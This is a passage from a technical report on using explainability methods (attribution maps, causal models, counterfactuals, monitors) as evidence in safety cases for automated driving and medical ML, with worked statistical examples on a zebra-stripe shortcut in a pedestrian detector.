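The document also has a section on evaluating the explanation component and an informative annex on concerns and limitations. Therefore, a method's inclusion in the list does not prove that it works on a particular detector.

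### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than the road-vehicle bodies in separating the purposes of explanations. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, treats "development and post-operations" explainability as part of AI assurance and "operational" explainability as part of human factors. Engineers and investigators need the first kind to examine a system before approval or after an incident. Pilots and air traffic controllers need the second while they work. If a camera system warns a pilot of an aircraft ahead, a few words on the display may be enough for the pilot, but the engineers who approve the system might want to know whether it responds to the aircraft or to its condensation trail.

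None of this is binding law yet. EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may not be present. In a separate proposal from November 2025, NPA 2025-07, EASA proposes detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA's summary of its work for a September 2026 conference doesn't list one.

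The summary *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) describes explainability as part of the information people need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. It says the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. This gives makers a lot of freedom, but it also means they can't know in advance what will satisfy the authority.

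EASA's position is that if an approved organization relies on the output of an AI-based tool in safety-related work without fully and independently verifying it, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The same principle would make sense for programs that compute attribution maps. An engineer who uses a map only to decide which images to edit next checks what it suggests by making the edits, but one who puts the map into the safety case as proof is relying on the program and should have evidence that it works. ISO/PAS 8800 also has a clause on confidence in software tools.

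### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law and has been in force since 1 August 2024, although its obligations apply in phases. Among the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2, Article 13 comes closest to requiring explanations. It requires these systems to be transparent enough that the organizations and people using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately.

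For cars and aircraft, these requirements mostly don't apply directly. The Act as adopted in 2024 lets the laws on vehicle type approval and civil aviation keep their own approval systems, but amends them so that the European Commission must take the requirements of Section 2 into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components. NPA 2025-07 is part of this process for aviation. A carmaker's duties on perception networks will therefore depend on later vehicle rules.

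It is not obvious how those rules could apply Article 13 to a pedestrian detector. The detector sends its output to the software that plans the car's path, and no person interprets it during the drive. The people who would benefit from an explanation are the engineers and the approval authority, but Article 13 is written mainly for users.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

If a standard requires a chain of causes and effects, the carmaker needs to know which methods can support a causal claim. To answer this, Priyadershi and colleagues use a hierarchy by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which sorts questions into three levels.

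The lowest level is association, or what tends to occur together. Suppose an engineer collects 2,000 frames with one pedestrian each, half of them in fog:

| Weather | Daylight frames | Missed | Dusk frames | Missed | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 18 | 100 | 12 | 3% |
| Fog | 200 | 4 | 800 | 96 | 10% |

The detector misses people more than three times as often in fog as in clear weather because most of the foggy frames in these data are from dusk, when poor light causes more misses. It misses 2% of people in daylight and 12% at dusk, with or without fog.

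The middle level is intervention, or what would happen if somebody changed one thing and left the rest alone. Pearl writes $do(\text{fog})$ for setting the weather to fog regardless of the time of day. If the lighting $l$ is the only thing that distorts the comparison, the engineer can calculate the answer from the table:

$$P(\text{miss}\mid do(\text{fog})) = \sum_l P(\text{miss}\mid \text{fog}, l)\,P(l) = 0.02\times 0.55 + 0.12\times 0.45 = 6.5\%$$

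Here 0.55 and 0.45 are the shares of daylight and dusk frames among all 2,000. The same calculation for clear weather also gives 6.5%, so fog has no effect on the average miss rate. Training on more dusk images might help, but more foggy images would not.

The highest level is the counterfactual, which concerns a single case. If the detector missed a particular man in fog at dusk, an investigator may want to know whether it would have found him without the fog. The average effect of fog can't answer this, because fog could cause some misses and prevent as many others. To answer a higher-level question from lower-level knowledge, the engineer also needs an experiment or an assumption about what causes what.

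A structural causal model contains such assumptions. It consists of a diagram and an equation for each variable. In the diagram, an arrow from fog to the miss rate means that fog directly affects the miss rate. If the diagram and the equations are right, an analyst can use the model to answer questions at all three levels.

### A rubric for choosing methods

Priyadershi and colleagues turned ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262 and AMLAS into 19 criteria and grouped them by seven stages in the life of a driving system. For example, hazard identification has four criteria:

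- a directed chain from cause to effect
- a number for the size of the effect
- control of confounding, which is the kind of distortion that the dusk frames cause in the fog example
- a list of triggering conditions

They then scored six classes of explanation method: SHAP, Grad-CAM, counterfactual explanations, structural causal models, causal tracing, and the written reasons that some driving networks produce along with a path for the vehicle. The score depends only on the type of output. A method satisfies a criterion (2 points) if its output inherently contains what the criterion requires, partly satisfies it (1 point) if the output implies this without guaranteeing it, and otherwise fails (0 points). For example, a structural causal model satisfies the criterion of a directed chain because its diagram consists of arrows, a counterfactual partly satisfies it because it shows one path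 at a time, and SHAP fails because a ranked list of features has no arrows, however accurate it is.

| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasons | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

For each stage, the rubric compares the better of the two causal methods with the best of the other four. If $C$ is the set of criteria at that stage and $\sigma$ is a method's total score on them, the gap is

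$$\Delta = \frac{\max\sigma_{\text{causal}} - \max\sigma_{\text{other}}}{2|C|}$$

At the hazard identification stage, the structural causal model scores 8 out of 8 and the next-best method, the counterfactual, scores 3, a gap of (8 − 3)/8, or 62.5%. Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary wherever the gap is at least 30%. The table gives the scores for all seven stages, some of them calculated from the published totals and gaps.

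| Stage | Criteria | Best causal method | Best other method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | +62.5% |
| Safety requirements | 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Data management | 3 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | +50% |
| Model development | 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | −50% |
| Model verification | 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Monitoring in operation | 3 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 |
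| Incident investigation | 4 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | +50% |

By this rubric, Grad-CAM is suitable only for verification, and SHAP only for verification and safety requirements. At the three stages with a large gap, the gap would stay above 30% even if any single score changed by one step. For example, lowering one of the causal model's scores by one step at hazard identification gives a gap of (7 − 3)/8, or 50%.

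### How far the rubric depends on its reading of the standards

That check covers one score at a time, but a different reading of the standards would change several at once. Priyadershi and colleagues concede that they chose to read "causal" in Pearl's sense, and that other readings would favour causal methods less. Engineers often use the word more loosely. In a fault tree, for example, an engineer claims that one event leads to another, and may support the claim with a mixture of tests, physics and experience. Abbaspour and colleagues include fault trees among the recommended techniques, so ISO/PAS 8800 probably doesn't require Pearl's mathematics.

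The rubric also requires a single method's output to contain the whole chain from triggering condition to hazard. Under the standard, the safety analysis must support that chain, and it can combine several pieces of evidence that each cover only part of it. An engineer might suspect the stripes after looking at a map, measure their effect with edited images, and use a simulation to show that the car then brakes too late.

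The rubric includes counterfactual explanations, but its most important omission is other methods that change the input, namely controlled edits and masking methods such as D-RISE. Both are literally interventions. When painting asphalt over the stripes lowers the woman's score, the edit caused the drop. Controlled edits could partly satisfy the rubric's criterion of a directed chain, as counterfactuals do. They would fully satisfy the criteria for effect size and confounding control, and partly satisfy the one for listing triggering conditions, since they cover only what somebody thought to edit. With the resulting 6 points out of 8, the gap at hazard identification would shrink to 25%, and causal models would no longer count as necessary there.

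Editing the stripes of a zebra crossing in an image shows how they affect the detector, but not how many more people it would miss on roads without crossings. Pedestrians on those roads may also walk faster, cross at odd angles or step out between parked cars. Under a stricter view that takes these differences into account, controlled edits would only partly satisfy the criteria of effect size and confounding control. They would get 4 points, and the gap would be 50%. The verdict therefore depends on whether a "triggering condition" means something in the image or something in the world, which the safety case has to specify anyway.

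The four authors also assigned the scores themselves, and all of them work at NVIDIA, which sells computers and software for automated driving. They plan to have two or three outside raters repeat the scoring, and promise to downgrade any verdict the raters contest.

### Admissible evidence can still be wrong

Evidence is admissible under the rubric if it is the right type, even if it describes the system incorrectly. For example, a causal diagram with randomly drawn arrows would get full marks for having a directed chain. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge this, and their experiment shows how much it matters.

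The researchers used 1,996 recorded driving clips and an NVIDIA network that takes camera images and produces a driving path with written reasons for it. They ran each clip through the network once unchanged and 39 times with an artificial disturbance of varying strength. The seven types of disturbance were brightness, darkness, noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor. The researchers recorded how far each disturbance moved the planned path, then used software to infer a causal diagram from the results.

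A direct comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips showed that all seven disturbances changed the path, but with the experiment's usual settings the diagram connected only brightness, darkness and noise to it. A less strict statistical threshold added fog, but rain, motion blur and the blocked sensor never appeared. Priyadershi and colleagues attributed the omissions to their statistical test, which had too little power to detect smaller effects in sparse data. A structural causal model gets full marks in the rubric for listing triggering conditions, but an engineer who took the list from this diagram would have missed rain, motion blur and the blocked sensor.

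The researchers did no better at diagnosis. They correctly identified the disturbance from its effects on the system in 30.4% of cases, while always guessing the most common disturbance would have been right in 30.8%. In one clip, extra brightness moved the path by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal. The causal model's learned signal pointed to a symptom instead of the brightness, although such models get full marks in the rubric for telling causes from symptoms. SHAP ranked the brightness eighth, and the network's written reasons didn't change.

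SHAP's poor result is hard to interpret. The researchers applied it to a separate model that predicts the change in path from a table of features, not to the driving network itself, and that model accounted for only about 12% of the variation in new data. SHAP still placed the true disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of comparable failures, so it might help decide what to investigate first.

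The plain comparison did best. Priyadershi and colleagues added the disturbances themselves, to the same clips, so nothing like the dusk in the fog example could distort the result. The comparison therefore answers a question about intervention in Pearl's terms, at least for artificial fog and rain, though they call it correlational. Hawkins's haze test works the same way. An engineer who receives a learned causal diagram can check every arrow, and every missing arrow, by adding the condition to clean frames and rerunning the network. In NVIDIA's data, that check reveals the missing arrow for rain.

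## Explanations as evidence in a safety argument

Once a carmaker knows what kinds of evidence a standard accepts, it has to connect that evidence to the claims in its safety case. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and the tests of that code. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), a report from a research seminar, raises the question of what happens to this tracing when a neural network with hundreds of millions of weights implements the requirement.

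Few published safety arguments use an explanation of the network as evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted their evidence by type. About 40 explicitly used tests or other observations of behaviour, while only six explicitly used "mechanistic" evidence, a category that includes attribution and feature tracing.

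### Direct evidence, support and illustration

An explanation can be direct evidence for a claim, support other evidence, or just illustrate a point. An engineer can find out which by imagining the safety case without the explanation. If a claim would lose its backing, the explanation is direct evidence. For example, 300 attribution maps offered as proof that the pedestrian detector doesn't rely on zebra stripes would be direct evidence.

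In a supporting role, the explanation helps engineers choose tests, find gaps in the training data or analyse failures, but the claim rests on the tests. Without the explanation, a reviewer might ask why the engineers tested the detection of people on bare asphalt, but the test results would still stand. An explanation is an illustration if removing it changes nothing, as with a colourful map in the introduction.

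An explanation method's role in the safety argument determines how much the maker has to prove about it. If its explanations serve as direct evidence, the maker has to measure its reliability on this detector. A method that only suggests tests can be wrong fairly often, because the tests will expose its mistakes. But if an engineer skips a test because the method's maps look clean, the maps have replaced the test and need the same proof as direct evidence.

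Industry currently uses explanations mostly in a supporting role. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railway applications, describes them as an aid to debugging, validation and finding the root cause of an incident.

### A pattern for arguing that a model is interpretable

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer a reusable argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The maker has to show that the model is explained by the right method, to the right audience, at the right time, in the right setting, and in a format that suits that audience.

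The most important requirement for a safety case concerns the method, which must provide the type of explanation the claim needs and be faithful enough to the model. Ward and Habli warn that even explanations that closely match a model's outputs can miss causal relationships or change greatly after a small change to the input.

Ward and Habli's worked example is a DeepMind system that detects eye disease. One network turns a retinal scan into a map of tissue types, and another turns that map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians normally go through the same two steps. Ward and Habli argue that this structure is faithful by definition, since the explanation of the system's logic is the logic itself.

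This is right but incomplete. The tissue map is the actual input to the diagnosis, so an error that a clinician finds in it could affect the patient. But the pattern explains neither network, as Ward and Habli acknowledge. If the tissue map is correct and the diagnosis is wrong, the clinician has no explanation of why.

The larger problem is that an interpretable system can still be unsafe. A maker could satisfy every part of the pattern with a detector that misses one pedestrian in ten. To connect interpretability to safety, the argument requires a further claim, for instance that clinicians who see the tissue map catch a certain share of the wrong referrals, and a study of clinicians to support it. Ward and Habli leave it to future work to link interpretability more concretely to the properties a safety case must establish.

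### Weaning patients from a ventilator

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) starts instead from a safety requirement, which is that the network's prediction must be timely. The network predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready within the next hour to have the breathing tube removed. Removing it too early can mean urgently re-inserting it, and removing it too late prolongs the risk of pneumonia.

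The network uses 25 facts about the patient, such as heart rate and ventilator settings. Its AUC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, a much simpler model that people can read directly. Jia and colleagues use this gap to justify choosing a network that needs explaining. They then use three explanation methods at different points in the argument.

The first decision concerned the training data. Some patients had needed the tube again within 48 hours, perhaps because doctors had removed it too early, and such cases might teach the network to do the same. Jia and colleagues trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained without them was right that this patient still needed the ventilator. They then calculated how much each training case $z$ had affected the other network's error on the test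 case $z_{\text{test}}$:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{T} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient with respect to the network's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The result estimates how the loss on the test case would change if the training case counted slightly more. Of the 15 most harmful training cases, three were patients who had needed the tube again, and Jia and colleagues left the whole group out.

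That is suggestive but weak evidence. If such patients made up 20% of the training data, we would expect three among any 15 cases. The test patient was also a single case, chosen because the networks disagreed. Counting both networks' premature recommendations over the whole test set would have given better evidence for the decision.

To show that the network relies on medically sensible factors, Jia and colleagues used DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input. They averaged the results over the dataset. Sedation, the share of oxygen in the air supply and the ventilator mode scored highest, while age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero. The ranking matched published criteria for weaning and the views of the clinicians they consulted.

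In the safety argument, this ranking is direct evidence for a claim of "valid clinical association". But agreement with clinicians only makes the ranking plausible, and the stated reasons for trusting DeepLIFT are general properties of the method rather than tests on this network. Age could also decide the prediction for 2% of patients and still score near zero on average. An easy, direct check with tabular data is to change each patient's recorded age, keep everything else the same and count how many predictions flip.

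Jia and colleagues argue for robustness using counterfactuals for one patient, whom the network gave a score of 0.93 for staying on the ventilator. A program generated three altered versions of the patient that the network classified as ready to come off it. Each version differed from the real patient in at least five features, which Jia and colleagues count as robustness for this patient. They say the argument would need many more patients.

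The search showed that five changes are enough to change the prediction, but a claim of robustness also requires showing that fewer are not enough, and adding more patients would not fix this weakness. All three versions changed the ventilator mode, lowered the same pressure setting and added a successfully completed breathing trial. In one version, the other two changes were modest, such as a breathing rate of 26 instead of 24. The three shared changes might have been enough on their own, and running the network once with only those changes would have tested this. A completed breathing trial is also a good medical reason to change the prediction, so a network that responds to it isn't necessarily fragile.

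Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable for assurance but not sufficient alone, and that a system like theirs will often need clinical trials. In their diagram, they leave the goals for data quality and correct software undeveloped.

### Published work on perception

Explanations play a smaller part in arguments about perception networks. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) lists nine safety concerns about such networks and matches them with ten countermeasures. The work comes from Bosch and was partly funded by KI Absicherung, a German project on safeguarding AI-based perception in automated driving.

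The only countermeasure on the list for incomprehensible behaviour is the use of "gray-box" methods, such as Grad-CAM and networks that also output readable attributes of an object. Willers and colleagues say these methods can't make an analytical safety evaluation possible but can contribute to a safety case, for example by making the analysis of a test result more meaningful. They add that the maker must show the methods are trustworthy, which they call non-trivial.

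Explanations play a supporting role here and leave the concern partly open. A maker that uses Grad-CAM without testing it on its own detector has named a countermeasure but hasn't shown that it works. Willers and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows when a concern has been mitigated enough.

The European project SAFEXPLAIN aims to build explanations into machine-learning systems from the start. ADR Association's webinar announcement, *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements*, describes a lack of systematic ways to integrate explanations into machine-learning development and presents the project's "explainability by design" as a response. The announcement reports no results, so a carmaker cannot cite it as evidence.

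The broadest review is *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, by Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues. They selected 84 publications and sorted the methods into five groups by use. The examples and drawbacks in the table come from the review, and this report adds the third column, which gives the role each use would suit in a safety case.

| Use | Example from perception | Suitable role | Drawback |
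|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable design | A pedestrian detector that learns prototypes engineers can inspect | Support, or direct evidence if tests confirm what the prototypes stand for | Defining the concepts takes expert knowledge |
| Surrogate model | A random forest that predicts an object detector's score from facts about the surroundings | Support, by suggesting test conditions | Attributions can be inconsistent or wrong |
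| Monitoring | A readable model that checks the main network's output during the drive | Direct evidence, if the maker has measured what the monitor catches | Uses computing time and may overlook unsafe outputs |
| Auxiliary explanation | A heat map produced along with the output | Support or illustration | Often reveals too little, and can look plausible while being wrong |
| Interpretable validation | Readable descriptions of traffic situations in which the vehicle fails | Support, by adding test scenarios | Too slow to use during the drive |

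The review describes what researchers have tried but doesn't establish how well it works. It included only publications that proposed something concrete and gave safety or trust as a motive, whether or not they showed that the proposal made a vehicle safer. Only five works fall under interpretable validation, which is closest to ordinary safety testing.

Some of the reviewed tools would fit easily into a carmaker's routine. ScrutinAI lets engineers sort a network's results by properties, such as which of a pedestrian's body parts are visible, and look for weaknesses linked to them. Other researchers computed heat maps for a network that finds bus chargers, then used the maps to spot detections made for spurious reasons and to vary the training images. The evidence that this improved the network would be its performance in new tests.

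### Monitors in a moving car

An explanation can also become part of the safety mechanism. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a monitor for traffic-sign recognition that covers parts of the sign, computes a saliency map and measures its distance from a stored map for that type of sign. If the network classifies a sign as a stop sign but the map differs from the usual one, the monitor can raise an alarm. Another monitor uses a concept bottleneck model, run alongside an object detector, to check whether the detector's output is plausible.

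Stored maps suit stop signs, which all look much alike. Pedestrians differ in pose, clothing and surroundings, so an unusual map might only mean that a pedestrian is carrying a ladder. Maps can also take too long to compute. If a detector takes 14 milliseconds per run and the monitor covers up 100 image patches one at a time, a map takes 1.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 19 metres. A saliency monitor can also only explain detections, so it can't warn of a pedestrian the detector missed.

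A concept model can detect legs and heads independently of the detector's boxes, so it could detect a person the detector missed. How much it helps depends on whether the two networks miss the same people. Suppose the detector misses 2% of people on bare asphalt and the concept model misses 10% of them. If their failures are independent, 0.2% of those people are missed by both. If both networks learned the stripe shortcut from the same images, the figure could be close to 2%.

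False alarms limit how useful any monitor can be. A detector that outputs five objects per frame at 10 frames per second makes 50 detections per second. If the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises a false alarm every 20 seconds on average, which is far too often to trigger emergency braking each time. The car could instead respond more mildly by giving radar more weight.

The maker can count the monitor as a safeguard in the safety case after measuring how many dangerous outputs it catches and how often it raises false alarms. Readable concepts may help engineers find out why an alarm occurred, but a monitor without them would protect pedestrians better if it caught more dangerous outputs and raised fewer false alarms.

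### An example argument about zebra stripes

In the running example, engineers found that the pedestrian detector relied on the stripes of zebra crossings. Suppose the carmaker has since retrained the detector with more images of people on bare asphalt, and now wants to claim that it does not rely on crossing stripes to detect pedestrians.

This wording is too vague to test, because a tiny effect on the score is harmless. A better claim is that in towns in daylight, removing the stripes would make the detector miss fewer than 1% of the pedestrians it now detects on crossings. Anyone challenging the evidence for this claim can look for defeaters. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, describe these as explicit counterarguments that the maker has to answer or openly accept as remaining risk.

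The carmaker offers an instance-based explanation, a model-based explanation and a direct test, all with invented results:

| Evidence | Result | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| D-RISE maps for 300 randomly chosen detections on crossings | No map shows that the detection relied on the stripes | The maps or their reviewers overlook real reliance, or the frames come from only a few streets |
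| TCAV score for stripes, with similar roads without stripes as the comparison | 0.52, within the range of 0.38 to 0.63 for random concepts | The concept vector represents something other than stripes, or the detector relies on stripes in only a few frames |
| Asphalt painted over the stripes in frames with 2,940 detected pedestrians | The detector loses 12 of them | The retouching leaves traces of the stripes, or the edited frames differ from real roads in a way that matters |

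The old version of the detector can help answer the first two challenges, because engineers already know from edited images that it relied on stripes. They should run both explanation methods on it with the same settings and reviewers. If the old detector's maps also look clean, the new detector's clean maps are not evidence that it stopped relying on stripes. Neither is a TCAV score of 0.52 if both versions get it. A clear difference between the versions would be good evidence that the methods can reveal this shortcut, although they might still miss a weaker remnant of it.

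In the direct test, the detector lost 12 of the 2,940 pedestrians, or 0.41%. If the cases are independent, the carmaker can be 95% confident that the rate for frames like these is below 0.67%. As a control, the engineers painted over equally large patches of plain road next to the same people, and the detector lost nine of them. Most of the 12 losses may therefore come from the retouching itself. To check whether painted asphalt is a fair substitute for a real road, the engineers could film the same people on a test track with removable stripes.

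The three results might also conflict. If the maps showed no bright stripes but the detector lost 8% of the pedestrians when the stripes were edited out, the claim would be false, and the engineers would have learned that they can't trust their maps on this question. If the maps showed bright stripes but the edits caused few losses, the detector might be using both the legs and the stripes, with either being enough. Removing the stripes would then do little harm until a parked car hid the legs. The bright stripes could therefore prompt the most valuable test in the argument, which is to repeat the edits with people whose legs are hidden. The engineers might find that the detector now loses 9% of them.

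The carmaker would still need miss rates from real roads without stripes to support the wider claim that the detector finds pedestrians equally well on and off crossings.

### What 300 clean maps establish

Let $p$ be the share of detections on crossings that the detector makes for the wrong reason, which here means that it would lose the pedestrian without the stripes. Assume for the moment that a map always reveals this. The probability that $n$ independently sampled maps all look clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

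$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 maps, that gives 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, a clean sample would have had less than a 5% chance.

Real maps don't reveal every wrong reason. If a map and its reviewer together reveal a share $s$ of them, each sampled map shows a wrong reason with probability $sp$, and the bound becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{s\,n}$$

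| Share of wrong reasons revealed | Upper bound from 300 clean maps |
|---|---|
| All | 1% |
| Half | 2% |
| One in ten | 10% |
| Unknown | None |

The last row follows because, if we don't know what share of wrong reasons a method reveals, that share could be zero. A method that reveals none would produce 300 clean maps for any detector, even one that relies on stripes every time, and collecting 30,000 maps wouldn't help.

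The carmaker therefore has to measure $s$. Its engineers could take 200 of the old detector's detections that edits have shown to depend on stripes, and mix their maps with others so that reviewers don't know which are which. If the reviewers identify 150 of the 200, the estimated share is 75%, and it is at least about 69% with 95% confidence. The bound on $p$ is then about 1.4%. Because this bound combines two 95% statements, the overall confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

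This measurement has to count individual maps. In the earlier experiment with planted shortcuts, reviewers could look at many maps from the same network before deciding whether it had a shortcut. They might find the shortcut in all 20 networks and still miss it in most individual maps, so a success rate per network can't be used as $s$.

The bound also assumes that the frames are independent. If the 300 frames come from 50 streets, and the six frames from each street always give the same result, the sample effectively contains only 50 independent maps and the bound rises to about 6%. Frames without stripes shouldn't count, because they contain no stripes for a map to highlight.

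Zhao and colleagues suggest a more elaborate calculation for their own measure, the probability that an explanation agrees with a human's. They would first check how stable explanations are under small changes to the input, use the result to set an initial level of confidence, and then update it with data from operation. None of these steps would measure how many wrong reasons the method reveals.

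Even a reliable bound on how often a network detects pedestrians for the wrong reasons can't be used to bound missed pedestrians, let alone accidents, because a detection that depends on stripes is correct as long as the stripes are there.

### The case for testing alone

Sceptics can make a good argument from the arithmetic. If the engineers test the detector on 300 independently sampled people on bare asphalt and it finds all of them, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate there is also 1%. That bound doesn't depend on $s$, and it concerns missed people, which is what the safety case is about. Explanations add another instrument that can be wrong, and the maker has to pay to prove that it isn't.

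*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives a template for a safety case built on error rates. The template starts with a limit on the probability that a perception error leads to a crash, and divides that limit among dangerous situations, such as a left turn in front of an oncoming car. For each situation, the maker sets limits on how often it occurs, how often the network makes the sequence of errors that would be dangerous in it, and how often those errors end in a crash. The template then subdivides the limits on errors by conditions that affect only perception, which gives error rates that the maker can estimate by testing. None of the claims in the safety case concerns why the network produces its outputs.

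*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) deals with boxes that fit pedestrians badly by adding a conservative processing step after non-maximum suppression. The paper argues that this step is effective and uses theorem proving to check the argument, which exposed missing claims. The step can work whatever caused the bad fit, so knowing the cause matters less, but it can't help when a pedestrian has no box.

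The reply is that test results hold only for conditions like those in the test. For example, if the dangerous sequence of errors occurs for 0.1% of people on stripes and 2% of people on bare asphalt, and 90% of the people in the test recordings are on stripes, the overall rate in the test is 0.29%. If only half of the people the car meets in use are on stripes, the rate in use is 1.05%, more than three times as high. Salay and colleagues' template, which subdivides by conditions, handles this correctly if somebody lists stripes as a condition, but testing alone doesn't produce the list.

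Willers and colleagues think it is hardly possible to predict which rare situations will be critical for a network, because the network responds to patterns in the data that people may not notice. In their view, field tests can reveal unknown problems only by chance, and covering every situation by brute force is practically infeasible. Chen and colleagues also see the incompleteness of testing as a core difficulty for self-driving vehicles.

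A defender of testing can answer that engineers don't need attribution maps to find the relevant conditions. Engineers could label the test images with 200 properties, including lighting, clothing and road markings, and use software to find which ones are associated with high miss rates. For the stripes, this would probably be cheaper and more reliable than reviewing maps, as long as the labels include stripes and the test data contain enough people on bare asphalt.

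The method fails if nearly everyone in the recordings is on a crossing. The shortcut then works as well in the test as it did in training, so there are hardly any misses to count, however the engineers sort the data. The position of patients' shoulders in the COVID-19 X-rays was a shortcut of this kind, available in both the training data and the outside test data. Maps could still highlight the stripes in such recordings and give the engineers a reason to film people on bare asphalt. But it is unknown how often maps would reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects, so a carmaker with a limited budget should first check whether its test data contain the same patterns as its training data.
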